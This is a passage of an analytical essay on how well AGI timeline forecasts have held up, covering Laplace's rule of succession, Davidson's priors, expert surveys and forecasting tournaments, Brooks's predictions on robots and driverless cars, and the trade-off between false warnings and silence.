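Researchers' failure to build AGI would count as evidence even if they had never made a failed forecast. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied a similar problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His *rule of succession* adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations, then takes the share of successes as the chance of success next time.

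Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this rule to AGI, counting each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as a failed trial. By 2026 there had been 70 failures. With the two imaginary observations, that makes one success in 72, so the chance of failure is 71/72 next year, 72/73 the year after, and so on. The chance of failure in all 20 years is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 90/91, which cancels to 71/91. The chance of success within 20 years is therefore 1 − 71/91, or about 22%.

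The simplest calculation from seventy years of failure thus gives AGI a better than one-in-five chance of arriving in the next two decades. Davidson thinks the rule is too generous, because it starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

Davidson fixes this by choosing a lower chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/*N* and failures count as they do in Laplace's rule, the chance for the next year falls to 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* failures. The table applies this formula to Laplace's starting point and to Davidson's preferred range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300.

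| Chance of success in the first year | Chance within 20 years, as seen in 1956 | Chance within 20 years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 95.2% | 22.0% |
| 1/100 | 16.8% | 10.6% |
| 1/300 | 6.3% | 5.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Past failures to build AGI are weaker evidence against it the harder we expected the problem to be. Someone who always expected AGI to take centuries learns little from 70 years without it. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is "not strong evidence" that AGI is unlikely soon. In Davidson's model, anyone who in 2021 gave AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 must have been relying mainly on a belief that it would take hundreds or thousands of years, and they could have held that belief before research began.

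The same failures are very strong evidence against the optimists of the 1950s. On Laplace's starting assumption, the chance of going 70 years without success was about 1.4%. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, it was about 81%. Someone who found the two assumptions equally plausible in 1956 should now favor the second by more than 50 to 1. We therefore have good reason to distrust whatever reasoning led Simon to expect so much by 1980, but much less reason to distrust a method that never implied early success.

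### Years, researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude unit because people put far more work into AI in some years than in others. Davidson also tried counting each fixed percentage increase in total research effort, or in the computing power used for the largest systems, as a trial. Both were growing fast, so the coming years would contain unusually many trials.

To see the effect, suppose that the computing power behind the largest systems has doubled 40 times since 1956 and will double ten more times in the next decade. If each doubling is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a chance of success in that decade of 1 − 41/51, or about 20%. If each year is a trial, it gives 1 − 71/81, or about 12%. Davidson's own estimates, made in 2021 with much lower starting chances, differ even more. These are the chances of AGI by 2036:

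| Unit of trial | Low starting chance | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column covers the case where serious attempts began only around 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. In that case, the failures of Simon's generation are almost no evidence about the present, because nobody then had adequate hardware. Davidson combined these models, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

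The starting chance matters most, and Davidson chose it by comparing AGI with other technologies. The result depends largely on the *reference class*, the set of past cases used for comparison. One class is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. Davidson lists 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. Another is developments that transform work and society, which come less than once a century and so suggest a chance below 1% a year. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could choose a starting chance three times higher or lower, or perhaps further away. The first class probably makes AGI's chances look too high, since a list of completed technologies leaves out the ones that people gave up on.

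Enthusiasts choose reference classes too. *Making AI Inevitable* explains that Kurzweil accepts that each individual technology levels off, but argues that a steeper one always takes over, so that progress as a whole is exponential. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams reasoned similarly from the growth of coal mining. He later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A skeptic who groups AI with failed prophecies and a believer who groups it with computer chips are both reasoning from past cases, and they cannot use arithmetic to determine which grouping is right.

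To choose between them, we have to look at the technology, which Davidson deliberately excludes from his method. His method estimates what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI. A person who has used an AI system in 2026 knows much more. The count of 70 failures also assumes that AGI has not arrived, which Brockman and Huang dispute.

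### The collected forecasts

The inductive argument also assumes that experts have kept saying AGI was near. The main evidence for this is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which used a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 predictions that gave a timeline to a single date. Of the 62 forecasts they attributed to experts, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern, so Armstrong and Sotala thought recent forecasters might be repeating their predecessors' mistakes.

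One theory is that people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts tested fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the evidence did not support the theory.

We should be suspicious when forecasts keep putting AGI about 20 years away. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the median wait after 70 years without AGI is another 71 years, and it grows by a year with each further year without it. Forecasters who keep saying "twenty years" must either have evidence of progress or be ignoring the time that has passed.

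Armstrong and Sotala expected AGI forecasts to be poor because forecasters get too little feedback. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right, but nobody forecasting AGI can do this. They also distinguished insight from "grind", or hard work with known methods, which managers can estimate fairly well. Forecasters who predict AGI from the growth of computing power assume that only grind remains, and many never defend that assumption.

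Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They took its age as a weak sign that a proof was probably not imminent, but noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve a major problem. If AGI depends on insight, forecasters cannot confidently say either that it is close or that it is 50 years away.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' forecasts look just like everyone else's, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model or an argument. As a result, Brooks, Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed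 that they had made an error.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. Among AGI researchers, 54% of forecasts put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The groups are small, but "always twenty years away" seems to describe enthusiasts better than it describes the profession.

The collection itself is also lopsided. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the group removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, which cut the 95 forecasts to 65. Some of the discarded entries were summaries of large surveys that the original database had counted as single predictions, so the opinions of dozens of researchers could weigh no more than one futurist's remark. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the remaining 65 forecasts came from three narrow groups:

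- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- 18 came from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s.
- 23 came from people whom one transhumanist, Alexander Kruel, interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

These 65 forecasts are not independent attempts by the profession to predict its future. Most had not failed when Armstrong and Sotala wrote, because their dates had not yet passed. The claim that experts have always been wrong depends largely on the 15 that had failed.

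The early forecasters do look unusually optimistic. All six forecasts from before 1980 in AI Impacts' version predicted a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Forecasts from before and after 2000 predicted similar waits, but most of the forecasts were made within 20 years of each other, so the similarity is weak evidence about the long run.

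*Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, from AI Impacts, points out that people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to publish a date for it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI within 20 years, and only those 50 publish their forecasts. If AGI does not arrive by then, every published forecast fails, although 95% of the researchers were right. The skeptic's argument would then correctly discredit the 50, but not a survey of all 1,000.

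We can correct for such biases without discarding the forecasts. AI Impacts estimates that forecasts are too early by less than a decade when people volunteer them, and by about two decades more when the forecasters belong to a group selected for optimism. If an enthusiast predicts AGI in 2040 and both corrections apply, a better guess might be the late 2060s. Even a correction that large does not make the forecast evidence that AGI will never come.

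### Dreyfus and the record of failed pessimism

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the argument from past failure when the field was nine years old. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, he found "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Simon and his colleagues had announced a chess program in 1958, but in October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. One reviewer praised a geometry program for finding a proof that great mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who wrote in about 300 AD.

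Dreyfus also tried to explain the pattern. He thought people could sense what was relevant without checking everything, separate the essential from the accidental, and leave things ambiguous until they needed to be precise, whereas the programs of his day required explicit definitions. To define when a chess piece is in "danger", for example, a programmer has to consider whether another piece defends it, who is ahead and whether there is a threat of forced checkmate. But some of those judgments depend on which pieces are in danger, so a complete definition is circular, and simplifying it makes the program play badly.

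Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus was largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers mostly ignored or misrepresented Dreyfus's paper. Seymour Papert's draft reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, opens by placing it in an "old game of generating curious arguments for and against Artificial Intelligence". Muehlhauser guesses that someone who spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject at that time, mostly talking to optimists, could easily have believed them, while someone who spent more than 40 would probably have sided with doubters like Shannon. Those doubters looked at what the machines could do, since they had no long record of failed forecasts to rely on.

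But Dreyfus also made predictions about what digital computers could never do well, and these failed. He called the area that includes everyday language "totally intractable" for them and thought they could handle complex games like chess and Go only to a small extent. Digital computers now beat the best players at both games and converse fluently. Dreyfus agreed with Shannon that such tasks might need a new kind of computer, in which no single component has a simple function of its own. Neural networks fit that description well, but they run on digital computers. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the techniques of the day. On that reading, he was right about the techniques, though a reader who took him literally would have been badly misled.

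Dreyfus's comparison of AI with alchemy has the same ambiguity. Alchemists never made gold from lead, but as he observed, people eventually did it by working on the nucleus of the atom. The story is a good reason to abandon a method that has stopped working, but not to abandon the goal.

Other pessimists did worse. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that computers could not translate languages because translation needs intuition, which he thought machines could not have. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who said nobody would ever build a plane bigger than the company's 247, which carried ten people.

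The pessimists' failures don't cancel out the optimists', because the pessimists were mostly wrong about particular abilities, while people who thought AGI was far off have a good record so far. But that record is less impressive than it looks, because someone who predicted every year since 1956 that AGI wouldn't arrive that year would have been right about 70 times, even if AGI were due next year. Predictions about particular abilities are a better test of whether a skeptic understands the technology, because they can be proven wrong before AGI arrives.

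### Evidence about dates and evidence about danger

The chance that AGI causes a catastrophe in the next 20 years is the chance that it arrives in that time multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Past forecasts of AGI are evidence only about the first number. If the second is 5%, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome in AI Impacts' surveys, then the chance of a catastrophe is about 1.1% using Laplace's 22% for AGI's arrival, and about 0.26% using the 5.1% from Davidson's central starting value. A skeptic who persuades us to use the lower chance of arrival cuts the estimated risk by about three-quarters without giving any reason to think that AGI would be safe.

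Seventy years without an AI catastrophe don't help us estimate the second number either, because there was no AGI to cause one. If anything, a history of overpromising is a reason for more concern, since developers who overestimate what they can build may also overestimate how well they can control it. Anyone who discounts a company's AGI forecast because engineers are too optimistic should also discount its assurance that it will solve the safety problems in time.

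A modest probability can be enough to justify preparation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, compares AGI to a war over Taiwan or an attack like the one on September 11. Defense planners prepare for such events even when they think them unlikely, without waiting for everyone to agree on the odds.

Skeptics can reasonably reply that this reasoning can justify anything. Suppose a stranger says there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a donation will save ten trillion future lives. Multiplying the two numbers gives 10,000 lives, more than almost any ordinary charity could save with the same money, though the stranger may have invented both figures. Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite, has a similar structure. Distant dates make the problem worse, because nobody can check the claim in time to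 hold anyone accountable. Even under Laplace's rule, the estimate falls slowly. After another 20 years without AGI, the chance of AGI in the following 20 years would still be 18%.

This is a good objection to tiny probabilities that nobody can support, and to multiplying them by enormous stakes. It is much weaker against a chance of 1%, or even a quarter of 1%, within the lifetime of most people now alive. At that level, the argument for preparing does not need to count trillions of future people. The skeptic can still ask for better evidence than a rule that uses only the number of failures, and for some sign that the preparations would work. The RAND report similarly notes that a 20% forecast gives a decision-maker little information about whether a particular action would change the odds.

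Preparation also has drawbacks. *Making AI Inevitable* argues that belief in a coming transformation pushes people to compete to get there first, so a warning could speed up the race it was meant to slow. A 1% risk easily justifies paying some researchers to study how to control advanced AI. Stopping a whole industry would need a stronger case, with evidence about how dangerous the systems are. Skeptics and believers can look for that evidence without agreeing on when AGI will arrive, for instance by testing whether existing systems pursue goals their makers did not intend.

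## How the caution compares with what happened

Anyone who said between 1974 and 2005 that human-level AI was more than twenty years away was right. The same prediction made in 2010 can't be confirmed for about another four years, though Brockman and Huang would say it has already failed. The accuracy of skeptics' predictions has been more mixed since about 2012, when neural networks began to work well. They have been much more accurate about machines that move around in the world than about software.

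### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

The AI Impacts surveys asked about particular tasks as well as HLMI, and a few of those dates have now passed. In 2016, the combined forecasts gave AI a 50% chance of translating languages by 2024, writing high school essays by 2026 and driving trucks by 2027. AI learned to translate roughly on time. ChatGPT could write a passable school essay at the end of 2022, more than three years early. The truck date is still a year away, and the dates for retail work (2031), writing a bestseller (2049) and surgery (2053) are too far off to judge.

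In 2023, respondents gave AI at least an even chance of doing three harder things by 2028: building a payment processing website from scratch, writing a song that could pass for a popular musician's, and fine-tuning a language model without help. By 2026, coding agents were already building websites and fine-tuning models. Researchers had been somewhat too cautious about writing and code.

Their forecast for HLMI moved much further, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted and human researchers checked, adds that the forecast for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Forecasters who have allowed for likely surprises should not, on average, expect to revise in one particular direction. A shift of 13 years in little more than a year therefore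 suggests that many respondents had not allowed for anything like ChatGPT and GPT-4. The revisions don't prove the earlier dates wrong, since HLMI could still arrive in 2060.

### A tournament held just before ChatGPT

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting, usually about world politics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute published the scores that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

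Both groups underestimated AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
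| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same advances in language models produced all four results, so it is fairer to say that forecasters missed one big development than that they made four separate mistakes. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' numbers a chance of about 1 in 500. The domain experts missed the development by less, which counts against the idea that AI's own researchers were unusually blind to progress.

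The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than simply extending the current trend.

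People who expected AGI soon have made good forecasts over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters thought the chance of it leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction was above 10%. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high on one coding benchmark (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too low on a cybersecurity one (62% forecast, 82% actual).

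They did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualized revenue, about half the real figure, and they overestimated by about three times how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. Forecasting one year ahead is also much easier than forecasting two or three years ahead, as the tournament did. Of these 421 people, those who expected HLMI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner, so the group's accuracy gives little support to the early dates.

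### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now runs a standing panel whose forecasts can be checked continually. Tetlock, Karger and colleagues describe it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Every month, 339 experts from industry, universities and policy answer questions about AI, alongside 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. Most of the questions are precise enough to score, unlike most public claims about AI.

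Some of the panel's near-term forecasts soon proved wrong. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The miss is less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together already solved three.

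A larger test came in spring 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, gives a system an 80% time horizon of three hours if it succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert three hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. In under three weeks, the record had risen by about 84% of the increase that the median expert expected by December.

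The same survey asked about AGI, which the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines as a system on sale that outperforms 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much as the human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

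People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. An expert who held the median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and would not reach even odds until between 2050 and 2065. That is surprisingly late, since the panel's AGI should be easier to build than HLMI (it needs no physical skills and can cost more than a person), and the 2023 AI Impacts respondents expected HLMI by 2047. Part of the difference may come from having to wait for a product and for panelists to agree about it.

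The panelists have slowly raised their expectations of AI. The institute twice asked them to place AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average started lower and rose about twice as much.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2025 the panel also forecast whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

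AI solved two major open problems in mathematics in the autumn of 2026. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) dates OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, to September 8. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had used as their example of a problem that needs insight. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes a statement on his website that he found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's model.

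Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs the next day and confirmed that the steps were valid. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

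Neither proof counts yet under the panel's rules. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains the conditions in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay institute must accept the solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. If AI only assisted, five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original and important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". The question therefore can't resolve as "yes" before late 2028.

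Mayland noticed the two-year rule and gave only a 2% chance for 2027. He will almost certainly score better on that date than the median expert, who gave 10%, even though AI had solved two of the problems by then. For 2030 he gave 40%, while the median expert gave 20%. One common score squares the gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. If the question resolves as "yes" by 2030, Mayland will score 0.36 and the median expert 0.64, compared with 0.25 for someone who had said 50%.

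The requirement about human mathematicians may also be hard to judge. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, which mathematicians were still checking. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were working on a rival solution to Navier–Stokes when OpenAI announced its own. If people could have solved these problems soon anyway, a panel of specialists might hesitate to say that this requirement had been met.

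Even so, the forecasts were poor predictions about mathematics. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. In a later survey, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035, but it had only 17 forecasters and required the AI to be "operating independently", a standard that Alpöge's collaboration with Claude doesn't meet.

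Demis Hassabis of DeepMind made a better forecast than any of them. In early 2025 he said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. A rival company solved one about two months after that period ended. Mayland, who had to decide whether Hassabis's claim was hype, thought he gave him more credit than most of the panel did. Anyone who automatically dismissed Hassabis because he was selling something would have been misled, though one good forecast doesn't make company leaders reliable.

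### The dispute over the scenario question

When the institute first published the panel's most widely quoted result, it claimed more than the survey had measured. Its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, said that experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, with AI writing prizewinning novels and doing years of research in days or weeks, and a 28% chance to "slow" progress. The survey had asked what percentage of panelists, looking back at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was.

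The two questions can have very different answers. One expert might be sure that the evidence in 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and expect nobody to call it rapid otherwise. Both could answer 23%, though the first sees no chance of progress that fast. After readers objected, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 question about AGI also depends on panelists' judgments, but it avoids this problem by asking how likely it is that a majority will agree.

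Critics also thought the "slow" scenario was not slow. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an expert eight hours, and robots could make coffee and load the dishwasher in some modern homes. The survey offered no scenario with less progress. One of the report's authors, who was not speaking for the institute, replied that panelists only had to pick the closest match, so someone who expected AI to stall could choose "slow". The author added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The closest-match rule is a reasonable defense of the survey, but it means the results can't show how many experts expected a stall.

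### Cars, robots and Brooks's scorecard

Cautious predictions have been most accurate about driverless cars and household robots. On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review it every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that his predictions held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall.

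In 2018, Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of America's 100 biggest cities before 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. In the summer of 2026, Brooks scored this prediction as correct 18 months early because he did not think Waymo could expand to five times as many cities in a single year. He also expected electric cars to stay below 30% of American sales until at least 2027, and in 2025 their share was under 8.5%.

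Waymo's cars still rely on people. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, many of them stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked intersections. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm, and that the outage had produced too many requests at once. In May 2026 the company pulled back from driving on freeways after several safety incidents.

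Robots in the home are further behind. Brooks had predicted that before 2028 no robot would help old people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing. By mid-2026 he had not seen a solid demonstration of a robot helping with even one. No one had demonstrated a robot that could find its way around nearly every American home, with its stairs and clutter. He had thought a laboratory might manage this from 2026, and he now thinks his later dates for a product, 2030 and 2035, are in danger of being missed. Brooks knows the problem well because a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes.

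Brooks's scorecard overstates his accuracy for two reasons. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" 2028 can fail only if it happens early, so a forecaster who names late enough dates will hardly ever be wrong. He also had to decide what counts as driverless. He predicted that no taxi service in a major American city would take passengers between arbitrary places without a driver before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo appears to do this already. Brooks objects that remote staff sometimes tell its cars what to do, and that companies had promised cars that would drive themselves. But he accepted such services when he scored his prediction about 50 cities, where counting them could not change the result. If he accepted them here too, his 2032 date would be much too late.

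Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published the key idea. Language models became the next big thing in 2023, building on a 2017 paper. Brooks says he had no idea it would be language models. He did get the timing right, which was roughly his aim, since his predictions were about how fast ideas spread.

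The difference between software and machines in the physical world fits Moravec's observation that perception and movement are harder to automate than they look. Mayland suggests another reason, which is that AI's capabilities improve quickly but its use spreads slowly, because companies have to build vehicles and satisfy regulators city by city. In late 2024, driverless cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips. The median expert on the panel expected 7.3% in 2027, while Mayland expected 2.2%, which is what the share would be if it doubled every year. The 2027 figure will be a good test of whether experts who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics overestimated how quickly driverless cars would spread.

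### What the record leaves open

Nothing has yet settled when AGI will arrive or whether it already has. The AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis may be close to general intelligence, or it may be exceptionally good at subjects where a computer can check the answer. Williams takes both possibilities seriously and imagines a world in which AI can solve the hardest mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky called the proof "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Oren Etzioni's warning signs had been achievements such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors, so people who agree on the need for warning signs can disagree about whether one has appeared.

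Forecasts of extinction risk are even harder to score, because they can be wrong for decades before anyone knows. In its 2022 tournament, the institute checked whether the most accurate forecasters held any particular view of long-term risk, but the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero. So neither Brooks's good record on taxis nor the accurate benchmark forecasts of people who fear extinction gives us much reason to share their views of AI's dangers.

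Estimates of extinction risk also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. Since these medians differ by a factor of 750,000, a group's answer of 5% is weak evidence of what its members would bet on.

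The panel's estimates do show how doubts about timing affect views of danger. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Counting only those two cases, an expert who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the risk at 3.6%, rising to 6% if they give it a 50% chance. Experts who keep underestimating the pace of AI are therefore probably underestimating its danger too, by their own reasoning.

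### The costs of the two errors

Exaggerated promises have hurt AI researchers before. Some lost grants and jobs after the slump of the late 1980s, and the field spent years regaining its reputation. Undue alarm could do similar damage. It could also lead governments to restrict useful technology, and it makes people less likely to believe the next warning. These harms are serious, but the field recovered from its slumps, and governments can repeal bad laws.

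The main harm of undue silence is lost time. If controlling very capable AI takes decades of research, researchers can't recover the years in which few people worked on it. Silence also affects who is ready to do the work. When Gates interviewed AI researchers in 2022, most had never heard of AI alignment.

A false warning and silence about a real danger harm different people, which may help explain why a profession would prefer silence. A researcher whose warning proves false may lose standing among colleagues. If the researcher says nothing and the danger is real, everyone suffers, but nobody blames that researcher in particular. For example, if a danger has a 10% chance of being real, and a researcher would lose 1 point of reputation for a false warning and gain 2 for a correct one, the researcher would lose 0.7 points on average by speaking. If the same warning would save society 100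 points when the danger is real and waste 5 when it is not, society would gain 5.5 points on average. The researcher therefore does better by keeping quiet, even though the warning would, on average, benefit society.

Those numbers are invented, and the answer depends on them. If acting on a false warning wasted 20 points instead of 5, society would lose 8 points on average, and the researcher's caution would help it. The value of a warning therefore depends on how people respond to it. The RAND report suggests matching each response to the evidence it needs. For example, governments can wait to see how AI affects jobs before adjusting policy for workers, but should base security measures on what AI systems can do. The report also suggests signs that should make planners reconsider if they are counting on a long wait, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own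 or automating more than half of AI research.

Researchers can also avoid both errors by giving probabilities. Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, and he was wrong. A researcher who had given it a 10% chance would have lost little when it failed to happen, and after a hundred such forecasts, colleagues could have checked whether about ten had come true. This kind of learning was nearly impossible because researchers were reluctant to speculate and nobody surveyed experts for more than thirty years after Michie did.
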